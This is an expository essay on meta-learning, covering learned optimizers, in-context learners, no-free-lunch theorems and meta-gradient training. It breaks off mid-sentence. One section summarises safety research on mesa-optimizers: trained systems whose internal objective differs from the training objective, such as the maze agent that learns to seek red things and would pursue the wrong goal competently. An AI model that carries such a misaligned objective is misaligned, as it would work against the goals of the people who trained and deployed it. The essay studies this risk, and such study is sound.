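# Learned Optimizers and In-Context Learners as Tests of General Learning Ability

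## What would it mean for training to produce a general learner?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system to learn. In most machine learning, a person writes the procedure that a program uses to improve at one task, whereas in meta-learning, training produces that procedure. Current examples include small neural networks that train other networks, networks that learn an unfamiliar function from a handful of examples, and agents that improve at a game by trial and error without any change to their weights.

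A learning procedure produced by training might work only on problems like those it was trained on, or it might work on a much wider range. Engineers care which is true because a learning rule that works on only one kind of problem saves them little work. It also matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI, since several of their arguments assume that training can produce a very general learning or search procedure.

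### Two loops

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a programmer chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest, gradient descent, moves each weight $w$ a small step against its gradient $g$:

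$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha g,$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. People designed this rule and its refinements by hand, and the same few rules train image classifiers, translation systems and robot controllers. That breadth is the standard Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, sets for learned procedures: they cannot replace the hand-made ones unless they, too, carry over to very different problems.

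Suppose an agency sends a cook to a different restaurant every week. Each week the cook learns where one kitchen's pans hang and which of its ovens runs hot. Over the years, the cook also gets faster at learning new kitchens. Learning one kitchen is the inner loop, and getting better at learning kitchens is the outer loop. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) use a robot chef to make the same point in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers could train the robot in a single kitchen and then adjust it in the customer's, but the first stage would not prepare it to adapt. Meta-learning would train it across many kitchens, so that it practises adapting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the single-kitchen method, known as transfer learning, as meta-learning with only one task in the outer loop.

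Beck and colleagues also give a simple machine example. An agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal hidden somewhere on the circle. Each goal position is a separate task. In the inner loop, the agent explores until it finds the goal, and within a few attempts it heads straight there. In the outer loop, a training algorithm repeats this with many goals and changes the agent so that it needs fewer attempts. A standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to reach just one such goal.

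In symbols, the inner loop computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = A_\phi(\theta_t, \text{feedback}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever changes while the system learns one task, and $\phi$ holds the settings of the learning rule $A$. The outer loop changes $\phi$ so that the results improve on average over many tasks. Running the outer loop over a set of tasks is meta-training. In meta-testing, researchers hold $\phi$ fixed and run only the inner loop on some task. Meta-generalization means good performance there on tasks outside the meta-training set.

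Beck and colleagues name two drawbacks of gaining this speed through meta-training. It needs much more data than ordinary training, and it fits the learning rule to the training tasks, which may make the rule worse on other tasks. The circle tasks illustrate the second drawback. They form a family, meaning that they share a structure and differ in one parameter, the position of the goal. An agent could master the whole family by walking along the circle until it receives a reward and remembering the spot. If the goal were halfway to the centre, that agent might circle forever without reaching it.

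### Three kinds of system

A learned optimizer replaces gradient descent. It is usually a small network, and *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) describes its input as a history of training statistics: weights, loss values, gradients, and the number of steps so far. It outputs an update to the weights of a different network, the optimizee. One run of the inner loop, from the optimizee's starting weights to the last update, is called an unroll, and its length is the number of updates. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) explains that during meta-testing the optimizer's weights stay fixed and only the optimizee changes.

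In-context learners of functions do not change their weights after meta-training. Most are transformers, networks that read a sequence, called the context, and use the earlier positions in their computation at each position. Researchers fill the context with input-output pairs from some function, add a new input, and have the network predict the output. The network holds what it learns about the function in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Large language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples.

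A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome without giving the correct answer. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions given what it observes, and an episode is one attempt from start to finish. Ordinarily the agent improves because an optimizer keeps changing its weights. An in-context reinforcement learner has fixed weights, and its policy $\pi(a \mid o, C)$ gives the probability of action $a$ based on the current observation $o$ and a context $C$, which typically holds earlier observations, actions and rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) reports a common hypothesis that the context helps on new tasks because a forward pass (one computation from input to output) carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on it.

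These systems differ in how much of the learning procedure their designers supply. A learned optimizer receives gradients. As Kirsch points out, meta-training then doesn't have to discover the main signal for improvement, though this also limits the kinds of learning rule it can find. A plain transformer receives raw examples or rewards and has to learn everything else from its training tasks. When one of these systems transfers well, its success may therefore be partly due to a component its designers supplied.

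### Optimizers and general-purpose search

The safety literature uses "optimizer" in a narrower sense than the one above. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

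Training might produce a network that meets the definition, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its objective could differ from the one it was trained on. In their example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things. In a new maze with blue doors, that agent would go competently to the wrong place if its skill at mazes carried over, and would merely get lost if it didn't. Much of the worry therefore depends on how general the trained procedure is.

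Learned optimizers fit this picture only in part. They are trained to optimize, and Hubinger and colleagues set that case aside because they were asking about optimization that arises unrequested, as a means to some other task. Researchers can use learned optimizers to test how widely an optimizing procedure works once training has produced it, but not to find out how often one arises unrequested. In-context reinforcement learners are closer to the case of interest, and Hubinger and colleagues identified two early ones, both from 2016, as the nearest thing to mesa-optimizers in existing research. But in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he did not know whether such systems really search, because researchers lacked the means to look inside them and check.

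A second definition is based on what search is for. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) writes that general-purpose search takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well by the goal. It need not solve every problem, and it need not list whole plans and reject the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the shops first looks for a free hour in the calendar, which eliminates most plans, and fills in the rest later. The key property in this account is that the search is retargetable, as when a route-finder accepts any start and any destination. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) conclude that the target therefore has to be an input to the procedure, not built into it. They also concede that the concept is unclear, since people agree that a chess program exploring a tree of moves is searching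 but disagree about natural selection and gradient descent.

Learning and searching overlap, but either can occur without the other. A route-finder with a complete map searches but doesn't learn, because learning requires something to be unknown at the start. Its tenth route is no better than its first. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with different odds. A program that keeps a running average of each machine's payout and mostly plays the best one so far is learning, but it hardly seems to be searching. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about in-context reinforcement learners, was reluctant to call this kind of update "learning". Some procedures do both, such as gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a search through possible weights.

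Researchers can test both learning and search for transfer. A test of learning gives the system an unfamiliar task, along with evidence about it, and checks whether performance improves. A test of search changes the goal and checks whether the plans change to suit it. If they do when only the input specifying the goal has changed, this is called retargeting. Neither test reveals the system's internal structure, so a system can pass without containing a search in Hubinger's sense. It can also fail even though its search works, because the fault may lie in gathering information or modeling the surroundings, which johnswentworth's definition of search leaves out.

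### What counts as evidence of learning

An agent can walk straight to the exit of a maze it has never seen without learning anything there, for example if every training maze had its exit in the same corner. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, warn that good scores on held-out tasks do not establish in-context learning. They propose a more direct check, which pairs the same observation with two different histories. The agent should choose different actions with the two histories, and it should earn more reward with the one that contains better evidence about the present task. A change in behaviour alone is not enough, because irrelevant material in the context can also change behaviour.

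A simpler sign is that performance rises as task-related context accumulates while the weights stay fixed, which Moeini and colleagues call in-context improvement. A good score at the first step can reflect old knowledge, but a rise during the inner loop must come from something the system has taken in since the first step. A learned optimizer's first step is also uninformative, because the optimizee usually starts from random weights and does badly whatever the optimizer is like. The evidence is how the loss falls over the whole unroll, compared with how it falls under a hand-designed optimizer on the same task.

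*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, goes further and calls a reinforcement learning process in the forward pass the only plausible explanation for such a rise on new tasks. That conclusion seems premature, because Moeini and colleagues describe another explanation, task identification, for early systems with limited transfer. The network uses its experience to work out which training task the current one most resembles, then acts as if it were that task. This also produces a rising curve. The agent on the circle improves from one attempt to the next, but it may be learning only which of its familiar goals it has been given.

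To separate these cases, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) sorts systems into four kinds of behaviour along two axes. The first is how much a system learns, meaning how much its predictions improve as it sees more examples. The second is how far it generalizes beyond what it has seen before.

| Behaviour | On training tasks | On very different tasks |
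|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | Good from the start, no further gain | Poor throughout |
| Task identification | Improves with examples | Little or no improvement |
| Zero-shot generalization | Good from the start | Good from the start |
| General-purpose learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

Task identification and general-purpose learning look the same on training tasks. A tester can distinguish them only on a task far from the training tasks, and only by looking at the whole learning curve, because a high final score could also come from zero-shot generalization. Kirsch and colleagues therefore measure learning as the accuracy of the last prediction in a sequence minus the accuracy of the first. They compute this difference for a task from meta-training, a new task made from the same images, and a task made from a different set of images.

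The categories are matters of degree, and a little probability theory shows why task identification is such a natural result of meta-training. Let $\xi$ stand for the unknown task and $C$ for the context. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\xi \mid C) \propto p(\xi)\, p(C \mid \xi).$$

Run and Ding interpret many in-context reinforcement learners as approximating this calculation, then choosing actions that suit the probable tasks. The first factor, $p(\xi)$, is how common each task was in meta-training. A learner that did the calculation exactly would give probability zero to any task that never occurred there, whatever evidence the context contained. It would earn the best possible average score in meta-training and still fail on tasks outside it, so the meta-training objective does not require a general learner. One could still emerge if the training tasks are so varied that identifying them takes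 a widely useful procedure, if the network is too small to store many special cases, or if designers built the generality in.

A rising curve is also stronger evidence of general learning the more the test task differs from the training tasks. The difference may be as small as a new draw from the same distribution or as large as a new family of tasks with inputs in a new format.

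## When are two families of tasks unrelated?

Researchers often test learned systems on "unrelated" tasks. If those tasks had nothing in common with the training tasks, a system could do well on them only by luck. Mathematicians made this idea exact in the 1990s with the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems are correct, but they rest on an assumption about the range of possible tasks that real tasks rarely satisfy. They therefore do not prove that no general-purpose learner can exist, although people often cite them as proof.

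### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered the search for a good value of an unknown function. The function $f$ gives each point in a finite set $X$ a value from a finite set $Y$. A search algorithm queries one point at a time, sees only the value there, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next point. It never queries the same point twice. Its score after $m$ queries depends only on $d_m$, the sequence of values it has found, so computing time does not count. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any sequence $d_m$,

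$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible function from $X$ to $Y$. If all functions count equally, the two algorithms therefore have the same average score, however one computes the score. An algorithm that always moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values.

Across all the functions that agree with the values found so far, each possible value occurs equally often at any point not yet queried. The earlier values therefore carry no information about where to look next.

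Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a search queries the points one at a time to find a 1. There are eight possible functions. Whatever order the search uses, it finds a 1 on its first query in four of them, by its second in six, and by its third in seven. The remaining function is 0 everywhere.

A searcher meta-trained on only the four functions that never decrease from $a$ to $c$ should learn to query $c$ first, which succeeds in three of the four. On the four functions that never increase, querying $c$ first succeeds in only one, while querying $a$ first would succeed in three.

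| Functions, written as values at $a$, $b$, $c$ | Success if $a$ comes first | Success if $c$ comes first |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Never decreasing: 000, 001, 011, 111 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Never increasing: 000, 100, 110, 111 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The falling functions are mirror images of the rising ones and just as orderly. The searcher does badly on them because it relies on the direction of the slope.

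### The theorem for supervised learning

In supervised learning, the aim is to predict a function's values at new inputs from examples with known values, or labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact version of the theorem. Let $X_m$ be the inputs whose labels a learning algorithm $A$ has seen, and let $L_A(f, X_m)$ be the fraction of the remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. If all functions from $X$ to $Y$ are equally likely, then for every algorithm

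$$\mathbb{E}_f\,[L_A(f, X_m)] = 1 - \frac{1}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of possible labels. With two labels the expected error is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. The result concerns only inputs outside the training examples, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So a rule that predicts the past will continue does no better across the eight histories than a rule that predicts it will reverse.

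Treating all functions as equally likely is a very strong assumption. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, it implies that a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

### Which sets of tasks does the theorem cover?

The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001, and Igel and Toussaint restate it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging any member's values among the points always gives a function in the set. When all functions in a set are equally likely, all non-repeating searches perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

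The three functions 001, 010 and 100 form a closed set, so no search strategy has an advantage on them. The rising functions do not form a closed set, because swapping the values at $a$ and $c$ turns 001 into 100, which is not rising. Igel and Toussaint also extend the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. In that case, all searches perform equally well if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability.

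Few sets of functions are closed. Igel and Toussaint derive a formula for the fraction in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. The eight binary functions on three points form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With eight points, the fraction falls to about $4 \times 10^{-75}$. This count alone proves little about practice, because nobody chooses tasks by picking a set of functions at random.

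Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that real problems usually have neighbouring points, and the values at neighbours cannot differ by arbitrary amounts. For example, a small change to a network's weights usually changes its loss only a little. Suppose the largest gap between two values of any function in a set is D, and values at neighbouring points always differ by less than D. If we rearrange the values of a function with gap D so that its two extremes are neighbours, the new function is outside the set, so the set is not closed under rearrangement. A similar argument works when a limit on the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) excludes the most rugged functions.

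When a set of functions is not closed under permutation, some algorithm beats another on some measure. The condition does not identify the better algorithm or guarantee a large advantage, and Igel and Toussaint speak only of a possible "free appetizer". *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) uses the condition as a sanity check. It shows by example that sums of two-variable functions are not closed under permutation, so looking for good optimizers for them is not pointless from the start.

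The theorem's other assumptions matter less here. Network weights are real numbers in theory, but Wolpert and Macready point out that computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, which makes the sets finite. For continuous problems with measurable functions (roughly, functions regular enough for probabilities to make sense), *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such results disappear except in extreme cases. *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) replies that measurability is an artificial restriction and that the theorem holds on any domain without it. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that revisit points, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) explains.

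A more important difference is that learned optimizers receive gradients, unlike the theorem's searchers. A gradient is defined only if points have neighbours, and it gives information about points that the optimizer has not queried.

### Is a general learned learner impossible?

Wolpert himself does not believe that all problems are equally likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool and puts more weight on a formula that holds for any distribution of problems. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, and $D_A(f)$ is the probability that algorithm $A$ achieves a given score on it, then the overall probability of that score is

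$$\sum_f P(f)\, D_A(f).$$

An algorithm does well when it scores highly on the problems likely to arise. Wolpert calls this being aligned with the distribution. In the three-point example, querying $c$ first suits a distribution of rising functions.

Preferring one algorithm over another requires an assumption about which structure real problems have. Wolpert shows that all algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible distributions $P(f)$, just as they do under a uniform distribution. So the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not by itself favour any algorithm.

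One of Wolpert's examples resembles meta-training. Professors Smith and Jones each choose a search algorithm for every problem they meet, and Smith's choices have usually done better. Predicting that Smith will keep winning is itself supervised learning, with problems as inputs and the winner as the label. The theorem implies that the pattern reverses in as many possible worlds as it continues in. The same reasoning applies if Smith is a learned optimizer and Jones a hand-designed one, so a record of wins on past tasks cannot by itself prove that the learned optimizer will keep winning on other tasks.

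But this reasoning also applies to hand-designed algorithms, and even to scientific practice. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each on data held back from its training and keeping the best. Wolpert notes that keeping the worst would do equally well under the theorem's average, but that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring to do so. If the theorem ruled out general learned learners, it would also rule out the broad usefulness of gradient descent, yet gradient descent is broadly useful.

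Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average more directly. Giving every possible labeling the same weight amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, and they argue that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption. They replace the theorem with a weaker statement that needs no average: for any algorithm that receives only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well.

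Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for learners that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Any learner succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many, a larger infinity. These results rule out a learner that succeeds at everything, but not one that works on most of the tasks people care about, which is all that "general" means for gradient descent.

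Sterkenburg and Grünwald also question the view that a learner receives only data. Many standard methods take a second input, a model, which is a set of candidate functions chosen by the user. One such method, empirical risk minimization, picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The method is the same for every problem, and the user's choice of candidates supplies the inductive bias, the assumptions that favour some predictions over others. Theory can guarantee only that the method does well relative to the candidates it is given.

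This distinction separates the systems in the previous section. A person who uses a learned optimizer also chooses the optimizee, and a network designed for images has assumptions about images built in, so the optimizer does not have to contain them. A plain transformer has no separate network to supply such assumptions, so generality seems harder for it to achieve, although a prompt that describes the task as well as giving examples could supply them.

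### Do simple worlds allow general learners?

Another reply is to replace the uniform average with one that gives simpler functions more weight. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can produce a string of a million 1s, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself can produce a record of a million coin tosses. If $K(f)$ is the complexity of a function $f$ in bits, a simplicity-weighted average gives $f$ a weight roughly proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

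Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this type of weighting, some algorithm beats chance at classification. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also describe a learner that always chooses the simplest function consistent with its examples. It performs well on structured problems if the examples are good, but a computer can only approach its choices in the limit.

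The condition about examples matters even for this idealized learner, because a preference for simplicity does not make up for training data that leave out the relevant variation. Suppose each of the sixteen strings of four binary digits is labeled by its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which mislabels the other eight. With a random selection of examples, the learner would probably find the right rule.

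Simplicity helps less with search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, show that some searches do better than others under a simplicity weighting, but that the expected number of queries needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because of needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 0 everywhere except at one point. With a million points, about 20 bits are enough to specify the needle's location. Yet these functions form a set closed under permutation, so every strategy needs about 500,000 queries on average. Everitt and colleagues add that the constant in their general bound may be as small as $2^{-100}$ for an optimizer with a 100-bit description, so the bound matters little in practice.

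So simplicity helps a general predictor more than it helps a general blind searcher. But general-purpose search usually uses the structure of the problem to rule out most plans without trying them, as the shopper with the calendar does. Wolpert and Macready exclude some of these methods from their theorem, including branch and bound, which uses the costs of partial solutions to discard groups of complete ones.

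Wolpert replies to all simplicity-based arguments that they assume a particular $P(f)$, so they do not refute the theorem. He is right, and the dispute is therefore an empirical one about what real tasks are like.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data are simple and that one learner can exploit this in several domains. They first compressed two large datasets with a standard program, including the size of the decompression program in the totals. Amazon reviews shrank to 393.2 megabytes, compared with 836.7 when shuffled first. Recorded speech shrank to 8.36 gigabytes, compared with 9.69 when shuffled first. Uniformly random data would almost never compress this well. But text and speech could be compressible for different reasons, in which case one learner might still not suit both.

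Their cross-domain experiment addresses this gap. They took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into an image with one feature per pixel. They then trained small convolutional networks on these images. Convolutional networks are designed for images and look for local patterns wherever they occur, so they should be a poor fit for tables, where neighbouring columns need not be related. The networks still predicted the labels well.

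Goldblum and colleagues explain the result with a bound on the error rate for new examples, $R(h)$, of a trained network $h$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error rate on $n$ training examples and $K_p(h)$ is a version of the network's complexity, which they bound from above by compressing the network. If a network compressed to 1,000 bits and had 100,000 training examples, for instance, its error on new examples would exceed its training error by at most about six percentage points, with 99% confidence. For the image networks trained on tables, the bound came close to the error they measured, so the networks' simplicity accounts for most of their success.

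The experiment is good evidence against the claim that every domain needs its own kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about learned learners. Goldblum and colleagues used a hand-designed optimizer to train a new network on each table, so what carried over was a human design. The experiment did not test whether meta-training can find an equally broad procedure.

Another of their experiments does measure what training can add. They generated sequences of 100 binary digits with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The average complexity was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, about 98.0 for GPT-2 with random weights, and between 46.3 and 60.8 for trained versions. Nearly all of the preference for simple sequences therefore came from training rather than from the architecture. Repetition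 is a narrow form of simplicity, but the result shows that training on structured data can strengthen a bias that is useful in more than one domain.

### A usable meaning of "unrelated"

The rising and falling functions show why "unrelated" cannot mean "sharing no structure". Six functions belong to at least one of the two families, and in none of them do the values both rise and fall. A searcher meta-trained on all six could learn to query both ends before the middle. It would find a 1 within two queries in five of the six functions, whereas any search that uses one of its first two queries on the middle succeeds in at most four. Rising and falling functions are the same kind of task for this searcher, although they are opposites for the searcher that always starts at $c$.

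Relatedness therefore depends on the learner as well as on the tasks. For a given learner, a new family is unrelated to the training tasks to the extent that the regularities the learner has learned to exploit don't help it there. Those regularities can also hurt its performance. On the falling functions, for example, a random first query finds a 1 half the time, twice as often as the learner's habitual first query at $c$.

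This definition is hard to apply because researchers rarely know in advance which regularities a trained network exploits. If they call a task unrelated only after the network has failed on it, the label doesn't explain the failure. They need to describe a test by what they changed, regardless of the result. Four grades of shift describe tests this way, illustrated here with the agent from the previous section that looks for a goal hidden on a circle.

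| Grade of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New draw | Only the particular task, which comes from the training distribution | The goal is at a new position, chosen at random as in training |
| Left-out region | The range of a parameter within the same family | All training goals were on the upper half of the circle, and the test goal is on the lower half |
| New family | The kind of task, with the same input and output format | The agent must visit two places in a fixed order |
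| New format or new dynamics | The form of the inputs or outputs, or the effects of actions | The controls are reversed, so the command for left moves the agent right |

Ordinary statistics gives some assurance about new examples only if they come from the same source as the earlier ones. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, the probability is above 99% that its error on further examples from that source will differ from its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points. For tasks from another source, Wolpert's point about the two professors applies, and only an assumption or a test can justify confidence.

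The grades measure how much the testers changed the tasks, not how difficult the change is for a learner. An agent that memorized goal positions on the upper half of the circle may fail completely on the lower half. An agent that tries out its controls before setting off may easily handle reversed ones. A learner with a suitable symmetry built in gives equivalent results when its inputs are reordered.

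Whether tasks form a new family or a left-out region of a familiar one also depends on how one describes them. Rising and falling functions can be described as two families or as two regions of one family, the monotonic functions. If meta-training covers both, a falling function is another draw from the training distribution, so very broad training can make the same test less demanding.

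## How is an optimizer trained?

A learned optimizer keeps the form of gradient descent, $w \leftarrow w - \alpha g$, but replaces the fixed step $\alpha g$ with the output of a small neural network $f_\phi$ with weights $\phi$. The optimizee, its data and its loss stay the same.

### The update rule

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, give a standard version of the rule. For each weight $w$ of the optimizee, the network reads a list of numbers $z$ and outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$:

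$$(d, m) = f_\phi(z), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}.$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are usually both 0.001, which keeps an untrained optimizer from taking very large steps. Because of the exponential, adding a fixed amount to $m$ multiplies the step by a fixed factor. This helps because useful step sizes range over several powers of ten.

The list $z$ mostly contains quantities that hand-designed optimizers already use.

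| Input | What it offers the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The direction in which the loss falls now |
| Momentum: running averages of past gradients | A steadier direction, since each gradient comes from a small, noisy sample of the data |
| Running averages of squared gradients | The usual size of the gradient, for scaling the step |
| The weight's current value | A way to shrink large weights |
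| Steps taken, or fraction of training done | A way to take smaller steps near the end |

Adam, the most common hand-designed optimizer, divides momentum by the square root of the squared-gradient average. A learned optimizer can combine the same inputs in other ways. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found that removing the step count from the inputs barely changed performance, but without momentum the optimizer failed to converge. If the optimizer also takes the fraction of training completed as an input, the user must fix the length of the run in advance. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) point out that this applies to VeLO, a much larger learned optimizer from 2022.

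The same network $f_\phi$ updates every weight. If the optimizee has 20,000 weights, the network runs 20,000 times per step, each time with a different list $z$. A larger optimizee requires more runs but no new optimizer weights, so a network with about a thousand weights can update an optimizee of any size. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, chose this design because a network that took all the gradients as input at once would need far too many weights. But each run has information about only one weight, so Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, added a network for each layer and one for the whole optimizee, which pass summaries down to the per-weight network.

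Sharing the network guarantees only that the optimizer can run on a new optimizee. Whether it trains that optimizee well depends on $\phi$.

### The meta-objective

The outer loop needs a score for a whole unroll. Andrychowicz and colleagues write it as

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\, L(\theta_t)\right],$$

where $L(\theta_t)$ is the optimizee's loss after $t$ updates and the numbers $c_t$ state how much each step counts. Setting $c_T = 1$ and the rest to zero scores only the final loss, which is usually what a user cares about. Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Narrowing the Focus*, do this. Andrychowicz and colleagues weighted all steps equally, because a score that ignores all but the last step gives the outer loop little to learn from, especially if it sees only part of a run.

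The choice affects what the optimizer learns. Suppose one optimizer brings the loss to 1 immediately and keeps it there for 100 steps, while another holds it at 3 for 50 steps and then at 0.1 for 50. The first has the lower average loss, 1 compared with 1.55, even though the second ends with a loss ten times lower. Wichrowska and colleagues instead averaged the logarithm of the loss, which gives very small losses much more weight. On that measure, the second optimizer scores better.

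Researchers can also measure $L$ on data that the optimizee does not train on. When Metz and colleagues did this in 2019, their optimizer found networks that did better on new images, whereas a version scored on training loss overfitted. A follow-up, *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020), shows one tendency that such scoring can instil. It tested a learned optimizer on the loss $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$, which is zero wherever $x = y$. Adam stopped at the nearest such point, but the learned optimizer kept moving towards $(0,0)$, as if the loss included a penalty on large weights. Small weights often help a neural network on new data, but this problem did not require them.

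### An optimizer with one number

Kristiansen and colleagues note that the simplest learned optimizer learns only the step size of gradient descent. If the step size is $s$ and the loss is $\tfrac{h}{2}x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, then the gradient is $hx$ and one step multiplies $x$ by $1 - sh$.

Now meta-train $s$ on two tasks, with curvatures 0.5 and 1.5, both starting at $x = 1$. The meta-objective is the mean squared distance from the minimum after one step:

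$$\tfrac12\left[(1 - 0.5s)^2 + (1 - 1.5s)^2\right].$$

This is smallest at $s = 0.8$. The multipliers are then 0.6 and $-0.2$, so both tasks converge, the steeper one by jumping back and forth across the minimum. With this $s$, $x$ diverges on any task with curvature above 2.5. At curvature 4, for example, the multiplier is $-2.2$, so the distance from $x$ to the minimum more than doubles at every step.

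A step size of 0.4 would have converged on all three tasks, but more slowly on the first two, and meta-training included no steep task that would have favored a smaller step. The value 0.8 therefore reflects the training tasks. Under the four grades of shift, the task with curvature 4 is only from a left-out region of the same family. It is even the first training task in different units, since multiplying that task's loss by eight raises its curvature from 0.5 to 4 without moving the minimum.

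A network with a memory could avoid this failure. The ratio of two successive gradients here is $1 - sh$, so the network could take one trial step, work out $h$, and then choose a suitable step size. But on a narrow range of curvatures, memorizing a good step size works nearly as well. Wichrowska and colleagues tried to prevent this memorization. They started each run with a random step size between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, hid it from the network, and let the network output only relative changes, so that it had to judge the right size from the gradients. Other designers normalize the updates.

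### Estimating the meta-gradient

The thousand weights in $\phi$ are too many to solve for by hand, so the outer loop adjusts them with an ordinary optimizer, often Adam. This optimizer needs the meta-gradient, which is the rate at which $J$ changes with each weight in $\phi$. The direct way to compute the meta-gradient is to treat the whole unroll as one long computation and apply backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding gradients, from the last step to the first.

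The one-number optimizer shows why this breaks down. After $T$ steps from $x = 1$, the derivative of the final loss with respect to $s$ is

$$-T h^2 (1 - sh)^{2T-1}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and curvature 0.5, the meta-gradient's size after ten steps is about 0.00015. With curvature 4, it is about $5 \times 10^{8}$ after ten steps and $7 \times 10^{15}$ after twenty. One unstable task in a batch would outweigh all the others. In a real optimizee, the factor $1 - sh$ becomes a matrix. Metz and colleagues show that the meta-gradient contains a product of such matrices over the entire run, and this product can grow exponentially.

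The meta-objective also becomes jagged. Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, keeping all the randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically but produced very different networks. When the meta-objective is this jagged, even an exact gradient is little help in predicting how it behaves a short distance away.

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagating through the run. The researcher adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to $\phi$, runs the optimizer, subtracts the same noise from $\phi$, runs it again, and compares the scores. With $N$ such pairs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate is

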